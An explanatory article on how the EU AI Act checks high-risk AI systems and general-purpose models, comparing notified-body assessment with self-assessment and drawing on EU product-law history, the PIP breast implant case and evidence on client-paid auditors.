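# Notified-body assessment and self-assessment in the EU AI Act: how high-risk systems and general-purpose models are checked

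## The two ways the AI Act checks AI before and after it is sold

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, changed the proposal considerably before adopting it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed several deadlines and changed some procedures for checking AI products.

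The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The rules for a system depend on the risk posed by its use, so software that ranks job applicants faces heavy requirements, while a spam filter faces none. The rules for general-purpose models are stricter for more capable models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, divides the law in the same way.

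The difference between a model and a system matters throughout. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), describes a model as an essential part of a system. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, a public chatbot and a recruitment tool that summarises CVs are two systems that can use the same large language model.

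### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Providers of chatbots and image generators must meet transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most other systems carry no obligations; in its Q&A on the Act, the European Commission cites an estimate of 85% from the time of the proposal. High-risk systems, the remaining level, are the only ones that need a formal check before sale.

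An AI system can become high-risk by two routes. The first is through Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of Germany's national accreditation body, sets out two conditions that must both hold. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, meaning a part that protects people's health and safety or whose failure would endanger them. The product law must also require an assessment by a third party. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI used in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

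The second route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It covers software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

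The rules for models depend partly on how much computation was used in training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, the Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the same notice that the model is not as capable as the most advanced ones, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

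### Who has to comply, and when a product counts as sold

Nearly all of these duties fall on the provider. *Article 3* of the Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A software company that sells a CV-ranking tool under its own brand is a provider. An employer that uses the tool to fill a vacancy is a deployer, and has different and fewer duties.

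Placing on the market means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. No sale is needed. A free download counts, and so does access through an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. The Commission reads the term more broadly for models. It considers a model placed on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a service it sells, even if the company never releases the model. Models are outside the rules while they exist only for research, development or prototyping.

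One company can have both sets of duties. If a developer trains a large language model, offers it through an API, and also sells a CV-ranking tool that runs on it, the developer is the provider of both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system. Under Recital 97, the duties for the model continue alongside those for the system. If a second company builds the tool instead, that company is responsible for the tool, and the developer must give it enough information about the model's capabilities and limits for the second company to meet its own obligations. The Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as systems.

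### The vocabulary of conformity

The Act takes its method for checking high-risk systems, and most of its technical terms, from EU product safety law. The central term is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, automatic logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A conformity assessment of the CV-ranking tool would have to establish, among other things, that a recruiter can understand and overrule the ranking. The provider must repeat the assessment if it later modifies the tool substantially. If the tool keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial modifications.

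Any assessor, inside or outside the company, works mainly from the technical documentation and the quality management system. The technical documentation describes how the provider built and tested one particular system. For the CV-ranking tool, it might record where the training data came from and how error rates differed between men and women. The quality management system is the provider's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring across its products. These might set out who may approve a new version and what happens when a customer reports that the tool keeps rejecting older applicants.

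The Act's requirements are broad, and harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give them technical content. For example, the Act requires appropriate accuracy, and a standard can specify how to measure it. Providers do not have to follow these standards, but those that do can gain a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Once the Official Journal of the EU cites a standard, authorities must treat a system that follows it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. If the CV-ranking tool follows a cited standard on data quality, an inspector who doubts the data has to show that it does not meet the Act's requirements.

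Few providers can get this benefit soon. European Parliament Research reported that by late October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management systems, and were still working on the rest.

When the assessment is complete, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements, and affixes the CE marking, the two letters also found on toys and phone chargers. The marking is the provider's own indication that the product conforms, and many products carry it without any outside inspection.

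When the law requires an outside assessment, a notified body carries it out. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. A typical example is a laboratory that certifies medical devices before hospitals can buy them. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), each member state has a notifying authority that examines candidates, designates those that qualify, and notifies the Commission and the other member states, hence the term "notified body". The body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, but it works under contract to that provider. Jacobs and colleagues observe that legal scholars have criticised this arrangement.

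### Three arrangements

The Act has three arrangements for checking AI. Two are forms of conformity assessment for high-risk systems, and the third applies to general-purpose models.

The first is assessment by a notified body. For products under Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law and adds the AI Act's requirements, so a single assessment covers both a surgical robot and its software. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have fully applied harmonised standards. They can still do so if those standards also cover the AI requirements, and the European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that an AI component does not by itself make notified-body assessment mandatory. Some products, such as vehicles, are listed in a second part of Annex I and need no conformity assessment under the AI Act.

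Within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify faces in a crowd, can involve a notified body. Under *Article 43*, as the European Commission publishes it, the provider of such a system may choose between a notified body and its own assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Progress on the standards is slow, and if neither standards nor specifications cover the requirements when the rules begin to apply, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessor. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place.

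The second arrangement is internal control, in which the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act. Providers must use it for the other seven areas of Annex III, so no outsider examines the CV-ranking tool, the exam-scoring program or the credit-rating system before it reaches customers. The provider signs the declaration and affixes the CE marking based on its own checks.

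In most areas of Annex III, developers assess their own high-risk systems, even software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Outside assessment applies mainly to regulated products and biometrics. The common summary of the Act, that independent assessors check high-risk systems while developers of large models check themselves, is therefore wrong for most of Annex III. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the seven Annex III areas other than biometrics without new legislation from Parliament and Council, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

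General-purpose models come under the third arrangement, which has no conformity assessment, no declaration of conformity and no CE marking. Article 3 ties conformity assessment to the requirements for high-risk systems and CE marking to AI systems, and a model on its own is not an AI system. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, mostly requires providers of general-purpose models to produce documents: technical documentation for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises models), information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

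"Self-assessment" describes the rules for general-purpose models only loosely. Under internal control, the provider of a high-risk system follows a fixed procedure to check it against a set list of requirements, then signs a statement that the system meets them. The provider of a general-purpose model makes no such declaration, and these rules require it to assess risks only if the model poses systemic risk. The Commission also has a larger role than the term suggests. Providers may rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties, but the code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must put forward "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether those means are good enough.

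| | Notified body | Internal control | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Many Annex I products; biometric systems unless the provider has fully applied standards or common specifications and opts for internal control | The other seven areas of Annex III; biometric systems whose providers qualify and choose it | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| Who examines the product before sale | An independent body | The provider | The provider, where the model poses systemic risk |
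| Formal result | Declaration of conformity and CE marking | Declaration of conformity and CE marking | None |
| Main supervisor after sale | National market surveillance authorities | National market surveillance authorities | The Commission, through the AI Office |

Checks continue after sale under all three arrangements. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents from system providers, evaluate the systems and impose fines. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has also done this work for some systems, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Commission has sole authority over the models themselves.

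### When the rules apply

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply first, on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Because standards and national authorities were not ready, the European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, so member states can already appoint assessors. As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require any provider to put a system through either kind of conformity assessment, although a medical device that contains AI still needs the assessment that medical device law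 requires.

Even then, systems already on the market will mostly be exempt. The high-risk rules will apply to them only if the provider significantly changes their design. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type of system rather than each copy, so a company that sells the first copy of its CV-ranking tool to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to other private employers for years without assessing it.

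## Notified bodies in EU product safety law and how well they worked, 1985 to 2021

Governments created notified bodies decades before the AI Act, mainly to solve a trade problem. In the 1970s each member state of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, had its own technical rules for goods. A company that built gas boilers to German rules might have to redesign or at least retest them before selling them in France. The Community tried to replace national rules with common ones and wrote all the technical detail into the law. According to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a handbook on product law, lawmakers usually did so because they lacked confidence in manufacturers on health and safety. In some fields, such as measuring instruments, public authorities issued certificates themselves.

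Until 1986 each of these laws needed every government's agreement, and few passed quickly. In a written answer in March 1985, the British minister Paul Channon called progress "disappointingly slow" (UK Parliament, *HC Deb 27 March 1985 vol 76 cc220-1W*).

The European Court of Justice had already pointed to another way in its 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* ruling, about a French liqueur that was too weak to sell under German law. It held that a member state must normally admit goods lawfully sold in another, and may refuse them only if the refusal is a proportionate way to protect a legitimate public interest. Common laws therefore needed to cover only the essential requirements that could justify a refusal. But the ruling gave officials no reason to trust products they had never examined. The Community's answer was conformity assessment, which would provide evidence about a product that every member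 state would accept, without one public agency having to approve everything on sale.

### From the New Approach to the New Legislative Framework

The *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* set out four principles on which EU product law is still based. Laws would state only the essential safety requirements, and standards bodies would write the technical specifications. The specifications would remain voluntary, but products that followed them would gain a presumption of conformity, which the AI Act now also offers.

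Most products would need no approval before sale. The governments wrote that the new laws should not systematically require third-party certification, and they barred member states from adding their own pre-sale controls. National authorities would instead spot-check goods already on the market. A manufacturer could rely on an outside certificate, outside test results or its own declaration, although each law could narrow that choice for particular products.

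Independent bodies mattered most where there were no standards. A manufacturer that had none to apply, or that preferred its own method because its product was new, needed an independent body to attest that the product met the requirements. The governments therefore wanted the requirements to be precise enough for a certifier to use without a standard. Four decades later, the AI Act's rule on biometric systems follows the same logic.

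The European Commission considers the New Approach appropriate only where lawmakers can separate essential requirements from technical specifications, the products are similar enough to share requirements, and standards can address the hazards. Boilers and lifts clearly meet these conditions. It is less clear that software for scoring exams and software for assessing asylum claims do, or that a standards committee can specify adequate human oversight as it can the strength of a cable.

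Negotiators soon found that requirements and standards did not create enough trust between governments. A French official might accept the standard and still doubt a certificate from an unfamiliar laboratory in another country. Between 1989 and 1993 the Council therefore adopted common assessment procedures, called modules, and national authorities began to notify one another of the assessors they had approved under common European standards of competence. Lawmakers eventually adopted about 27 directives (laws that member states must write into national law) with New Approach elements, compared with some 700 traditional directives on industrial products. The newer directives covered whole industries, so their small number understates their reach.

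In 2008 the European Parliament and the Council rebuilt the system as the New Legislative Framework, which has two main parts. Regulation 765/2008 established the legal basis for accreditation and market surveillance and defined the meaning of the CE marking. *Decision No 768/2008/EC* is a template for future product laws, with standard definitions, duties for manufacturers, criteria for notified bodies and a revised menu of modules. It does not legally bind later lawmakers, who may depart from it if they give reasons. The two institutions conceded in its preamble that the earlier criteria had failed to ensure "a uniformly high level of performance" among notified bodies.

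### Modules A to H

A product can be unsafe because its design is flawed or because the factory does not follow the design. Most of the modules address one or both of these problems, and they differ in how much of the checking the manufacturer may do itself.

| Module | What the assessment examines | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| A | Design and production | The manufacturer |
| B | The design, or a specimen of the product | A notified body |
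| C | Whether production matches the specimen or design approved under B | The manufacturer |
| D | The quality system for manufacturing and final testing | A notified body |
| E | The quality system for final inspection and testing only | A notified body |
| F | Finished products, either every one or a statistical sample | A notified body |
| G | Every individual product | A notified body |
| H | The quality system for design, manufacturing and final testing | A notified body |

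Module B covers only design, so another module must follow it. Suppose a company wants to mass-produce a boiler with a complicated burner. A notified body examines a specimen and, if satisfied, issues a type-examination certificate. The company then has several ways to show that the boilers it makes match the specimen. Under module C it checks them itself. Under D or E the notified body assesses the company's quality system, and under F it tests boilers directly. This second step is cheaper than assessing each boiler from scratch, because the notified body has already assessed the design's safety.

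Module G suits products made in very small numbers. Module H suits a manufacturer with a quality system that covers everything from design to final testing. The notified body assesses that system and does not approve each design. A variant, H1, adds a design examination and a certificate for the design. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the notified-body procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act largely mirrors H1.

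Other variants fall between self-assessment and full outside assessment. Under A1, for example, the manufacturer does most of the assessment, but a notified body or an accredited in-house body must supervise tests of particular features. An accredited in-house body is a department of the manufacturer that does only assessment, not design or sales, and must show the national accreditation body that it is impartial. The European Commission recommends that lawmakers consider this option for innovative and complex products when the knowledge needed to test them exists mainly inside the companies that make them. That describes much of the AI industry, but the AI Act's two procedures, internal control and Annex VII, include no such option.

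The Commission tells lawmakers to choose the least onerous modules that suit the product, taking account of its hazards, the public interest, the structure of the industry and the method of production. Module A can be enough for a simple, low-risk product, but a more complex or dangerous one needs a more demanding procedure. The European Parliament and Council started with the manufacturer because it knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure". Even when a notified body takes part, the manufacturer alone remains responsible for the product.

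Under these rules, lawmakers need a reason to require an outside assessor, normally the degree of risk. The rule about burden sets no exact threshold, so two lawmakers can agree on the facts about a product and still disagree about whether self-assessment is enough.

Applying the modules to AI causes a more technical difficulty. Modules C to F exist largely because one boiler may differ from the next, even when both are built to the same design. Copies of a program are identical, so there is little to gain from inspecting a sample of them. But software changes through updates, and sometimes through learning after sale, so an assessor needs to check how the provider decides that a new version is safe, which is part of the quality system. Jacobs and colleagues found that several modules available for products containing AI, including B, C, F and G, require no outside audit of the quality system.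 The same AI component could therefore be covered by a quality-system audit in one kind of product but not in another.

### Who approves the assessors, and who pays them

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. It must show that it has competent staff, suitable equipment, liability insurance and no stake in the products it will assess. It usually proves its competence through accreditation, in which a national accreditation body examines it against international standards. Each member state has only one such body, which acts with public authority and may not seek a profit. Different standards apply to laboratories, product certifiers and auditors of management systems, because a laboratory that measures gas leaks accurately may know little about auditing a factory.

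Accreditation is preferred but not compulsory. An authority may evaluate an applicant itself if it sends its evidence to the Commission and the other member states. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object to an accredited applicant and two months to object to any other. If nobody objects, the applicant can begin work, and the Commission gives it a number and adds it to a public list.

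The national authority must suspend or withdraw the designation if the body stops meeting the requirements. The Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt, but under the 2008 template it can only ask the member state to act. Oversight therefore depends largely on national authorities, even though a body approved by one of them can certify products for the whole single market.

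Manufacturers can choose any notified body in any member state that is qualified for the procedure they need, and they pay for the assessment. This lets the bodies specialise and spares taxpayers the cost. It also makes the bodies' income depend on companies that usually prefer a quick approval and can take their next product elsewhere.

The 2008 template contains several safeguards against this. Notified bodies may not design, sell or use the products they assess, or advise the manufacturers on them. The pay of their managers and assessors may not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. A body that refuses a certificate must inform its authority and other bodies that assess the same products, so a rejected manufacturer cannot easily get a certificate elsewhere. But these rules separate only individual salaries from the outcome of an assessment, and the organisation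 can still lose a client by being strict. The European Commission also tells notified bodies to see themselves as providing a service to industry and to avoid unnecessary burdens, alongside their duty to protect the public.

Outsiders can struggle to judge how a notified body resolves these competing demands, because its staff must keep what they learn confidential. A contributor to the French medical journal Prescrire complained of "total obstruction" by the French body GMED, which refused to release data about a medical device, citing its contract with the manufacturer and professional secrecy.

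### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of the system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. According to FDAnews, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants. PIP chose a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined their design and issued certificates in March 2004 and May 2009. Module H1 combines the same two elements, a full quality-system assessment and a design examination.

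The approved design specified a medical silicone gel from NuSil. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a different, unauthorised gel. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP repeatedly over the following years without noticing. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Because the implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation, the French health ministry recommended that women have them removed as a precaution. An appeal court convicted PIP's managers of fraud and aggravated deception in 2016.

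The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, gives the most detailed account of what the auditors missed. PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, but made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP deleted the records of its unauthorised gel purchases from its database but did not falsify the NuSil entries, so comparing the gel bought with the implants made would have shown that something was wrong. The auditors had checked the purchasing department, and told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of such an audit.

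An unannounced visit would also have exposed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and according to the courts, employees hid the unauthorised gel only when they learned that an audit was coming. TÜV Rheinland could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the comparison was much harder than it seems in hindsight. PIP bought many raw materials for several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to isolate one gel and one product, then allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. The company said this would have made sense only if there had been signs of a problem, and that until late 2009 the reported rupture rate had been around 0.04%, in line with other manufacturers' rates. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the company as a victim of a sophisticated fraud,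 which the French criminal courts accepted, and says its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants.

#### Schmitt and the duties of a notified body

The EU's highest court considered that last argument in a German case. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. Because PIP was insolvent, she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what EU law required of a notified body.

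The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that, under the medical device rules of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But when it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies take part in the assessment procedure to protect patients, but it left national law to determine whether a patient could claim compensation.

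Whether auditors had to act therefore depended largely on what counted as evidence of a problem. Auditors who must act only on warning signs, and who look only at what the manufacturer presents, may never see a warning sign. French judges reduced this problem by treating the missing gel purchases as a warning sign, since the auditors had access to the figures.

#### The French rulings on liability

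The French litigation lasted more than a decade. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company liable to six distributors and about 1,700 women, and ordered payments of roughly $3,300 per woman. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, finding that the company had no duty to take samples or test implants on the market. In 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned that ruling, finding that a certifier had a duty to be vigilant, and the case went to the Paris Court of Appeal (Medical Xpress, 2018).

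A second group of cases produced a larger ruling in February 2021. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reported that the court had upheld TÜV Rheinland's liability and admitted the claims of 13,456 women. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported an order to pay each successful claimant €3,000. Three months later the Paris court also found the company liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

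In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case but quashed the part about damages, which it sent to Lyon. It did so because the appeal judges had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began in late 2002 and well before November 2004, when the auditors should first have detected it. The certifier's potential liability is now well established in French law. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites further decisions from 2024 that held it could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

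PIP is a single case that became famous because the assessor failed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often notified bodies miss serious faults or how many dangerous devices they have stopped. It is also weak evidence for self-assessment, since a manufacturer willing to deceive an auditor would be unlikely to report itself. It does show that years of regular audits can miss a fraud if the assessor relies on documents and announced visits. An assessor of an AI system could make the same mistake by accepting a provider's description of its training data or test results without checking it.

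Liability may encourage assessors to be more careful, but French courts were still deciding how much TÜV Rheinland owed thirteen years after the fraud was discovered. AI-related harm could be harder to litigate, because a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved, whereas a woman with a ruptured implant knows she has been harmed and can usually find out who made the implant.

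### Tighter rules for medical devices, and too few assessors

The EU began revising its medical device rules before the PIP litigation was far advanced, and the implant scandal increased the pressure for stricter ones. The main result was the Medical Devices Regulation, which Parliament and Council adopted in April 2017. Wery (2017), in *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux*, presented the regulation as proof that the scandal had led to consequences.

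Several of the changes address what went wrong at PIP. Notified bodies must visit each manufacturer under their surveillance unannounced at least once every five years, and test samples during the visit. For the highest-risk devices they must, where appropriate, check that the quantity of materials a manufacturer has bought matches the number of devices it has made. Experts from the Commission and other member states now help vet each applicant for notified-body status, so a lenient national authority can no longer approve one alone. For certain high-risk implants, a panel of independent experts also reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

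All existing notified bodies had to apply again under these rules, and many left the market or took years to qualify. There had been about 80 for medical devices in the early 2010s, but only about 20 had approval under the new Regulation when it began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Demand rose at the same time because devices with certificates under the old rules needed new ones, and many products that manufacturers had assessed themselves, including much medical software, now needed a notified body.

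By January 2023 there were 36 approved bodies, but the backlog was still severe. The European Commission proposed extending the deadlines that month, and reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and that notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Hospitals risked losing devices they had used safely for years. In March 2023 the Parliament and Council extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class.

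The shortage had more than one cause. Notified bodies complained that many applications were incomplete, and some manufacturers applied late in the transition period. The shortage is still the strongest practical argument for caution about outside assessment of AI. Medical device assessors had decades of experience and thousands of trained staff, and they still could not cope with a sudden increase in demand. AI has far fewer people who can both audit a quality system and judge a machine learning model. The shortage is a weaker argument against ever requiring outside assessment, because much of the trouble came from imposing stricter rules on the assessors while also giving them more work. Lawmakers could avoid some of that trouble by approving assessors before their workload increases.

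### Evidence on assessors that companies choose and pay

The best evidence on whether assessors are less honest when the manufacturer pays them comes from environmental auditing, since scandals and backlogs do not show this. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, much as a manufacturer does with a notified body.

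The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants and assigned each an auditor at random. These auditors were paid a fixed rate from a central fund, and in the second year they earned more if their readings proved accurate. Technical staff from engineering colleges revisited some of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. The other plants continued to hire auditors as before, and the researchers checked a sample of those audits too.

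Audits under the ordinary system were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particle emissions, when the true figure was 59%, and many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives, not from choosing better auditors. Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

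The experiment is good evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can give systematically false results, and that different incentives can change this quickly. The effect may not be the same size in Europe, because Gujarat's auditors faced little risk of detection, while European notified bodies answer to accreditation bodies, have a reputation to protect across many products and could face lawsuits like those over PIP. The experiment also changed several things together, so its results don't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements. EU product law uses only some of these ideas. Accreditation bodies and market surveillance authorities review assessors' work to some extent, but manufacturers still choose their assessors and pay them directly.

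The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can take a reading from the same chimney and compare it with the first, but there is no equally settled way to measure whether a recruitment system treats applicants fairly or whether a person can oversee it effectively. Two competent assessors might disagree in good faith. False reports would therefore be harder to prove, which makes assessors' incentives more important but accuracy harder to reward. The trial did not test whether outside assessment is better than self-assessment, because every plant in it had an outside auditor.

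The testing industry has tried to measure whether independently certified products are safer than those checked only by their manufacturer. During the 2010s its trade association, the International Federation of Inspection Agencies (now part of the TIC Council), ran a series of surveys in which it bought small electrical household appliances and had laboratories test them against safety standards. Some of the appliances carried only the manufacturer's own declaration, and others had a certificate from an independent body. The laboratories found dangerous faults far more often in the self-declared products.

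The association's members earn their living from certification, so they had an obvious interest in the result. The study's design would be a more basic problem even if a neutral body had done the work, because manufacturers of these appliances can usually choose whether to pay for a certificate, and careful companies are probably more likely to do so. The certified appliances might have been safer even without certification. To separate the effect of certification from that of careful manufacturers, researchers would have to compare similar products on either side of a legal requirement, or assign outside assessment at random, as the Gujarat team assigned auditors. Kettles also fail in ways that engineers have understood for decades, and a laboratory can test for all of them in a few days. An independent certificate for a CV-ranking tool could be worth less than one for a kettle until assessors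 have equally reliable tests.

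## The 2021 proposal and why most high-risk systems assess themselves

The Commission's first plan for regulating AI gave outside assessors a much larger role than the law that followed. The Commission published the plan in February 2020 as a White Paper, a policy document that invites comments before a draft law. The text, in the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)65* (2020), called for an "objective, prior conformity assessment" of high-risk AI. Assessors could test or inspect a system and examine its algorithms and training data. If a product already needed an assessment under EU law, the same assessment would cover its AI. For other uses, the EU might have to create new procedures.

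The Commission suggested that member states could entrust this work to notified bodies, and that testing centres could carry out independent audits. It argued that independent assessment would increase trust and ensure objectivity. But it also saw limits to checking systems before sale. An assessor cannot easily verify in advance that a provider will give users adequate information, and a system that learns after sale may need repeated assessments. Risks to fundamental rights depend on context, so the Commission thought later checks might be especially important for them. For example, a CV-ranking tool that treats one employer's applicants fairly could be unfair when a different group of people applies to another employer.

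### From the White Paper to the proposal

The White Paper drew 1,215 responses, including 406 from individuals, 352 from businesses and their associations, and 160 from civil society groups. CSER's *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, written by academics from universities in Valencia, Copenhagen and Cambridge, supported mandatory assessment by independent testing centres and advised the Commission not to drop or weaken it.

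More than half of the respondents who commented on enforcement instead wanted providers to assess their own risks before sale and authorities to enforce the rules afterwards. Business associations were especially likely to take this view. The result shows that self-assessment had organised support before the Commission proposed it, but it does not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part.

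The European Commission published its draft law, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, on 21 April 2021. AI in regulated products would go through the assessments that product law already required. Providers would assess the stand-alone systems in Annex III themselves, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

The draft came with an impact assessment, the Commission's study of a law's likely effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews these studies inside the Commission, gave the first version a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and accepted a revised one in March 2021. The Commission had compared a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding rules for high-risk AI only, and binding rules for all AI. It chose binding rules for high-risk AI only and added voluntary codes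 of conduct for everything else. As the proposal summarises them, the options differed mainly in how much AI the law would cover and how strict it would be. They did not include a choice between notified-body assessment and self-assessment for the same systems.

### The reasons for self-assessment

The European Commission explained its choice in the memorandum introducing the proposal. It wrote that the EU was at an early stage of regulating AI, the industry was changing quickly, and expertise for auditing AI was "only now being accumulated". It argued that internal checks combined with strong enforcement after sale could therefore be an effective and reasonable solution. It also wanted to limit the burden on companies and on notified bodies, whose capacity would have to grow gradually.

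Recital 64 of the proposal, which became recital 125 of the Act, gives another reason for limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Professional certifiers had more experience with product safety, and stand-alone AI systems posed different risks. For example, a certifier who knows how a lift can fail may know little about discrimination in hiring.

These reasons concern the supply of competent assessors, whereas EU product law usually justifies self-assessment on the grounds that the products are safe enough for it. The Commission had just classified software for hiring, credit and asylum decisions as high-risk, and its own guidance to lawmakers normally calls for a more demanding procedure when the risk is higher. A lack of competent assessors can still be a good reason to depart from that guidance, because a certificate from someone who cannot judge the system costs money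 and may give buyers false confidence.

But a shortage of experts affects providers too. A small company that sells a CV-ranking tool may employ engineers who know its model well and nobody who knows discrimination law. The provider has better access to its own data and design decisions than any outsider, but it also has a commercial interest in concluding that the product is ready.

Self-assessment therefore depends heavily on oversight after sale. Under the proposal, providers would register stand-alone systems in a public EU database, with information about the conformity assessment. They would also monitor their systems in use and report serious incidents and malfunctions that breached fundamental rights obligations. National authorities could demand documents and, on a reasoned request, the system's automatic logs.

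The European Commission estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff for this supervision, depending on what it already had. These inspectors would need much the same knowledge as the auditors whom the Commission considered scarce. However, an authority can concentrate on a few suspicious products, while a notified body has to examine every system that needs a certificate. To choose those products well, the authority needs complaints or incident reports, but people treated unfairly by an AI system often do not know it.

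### Why biometrics became the exception

The European Commission had singled out remote biometric identification in the White Paper. It distinguished identification, which compares one face with many stored faces, from authentication, which checks whether two images show the same person, as at an automated border gate. Identification in public places can affect privacy, dignity and the freedom to assemble. EU data protection law already prohibited processing biometric data to identify people, except under specific conditions.

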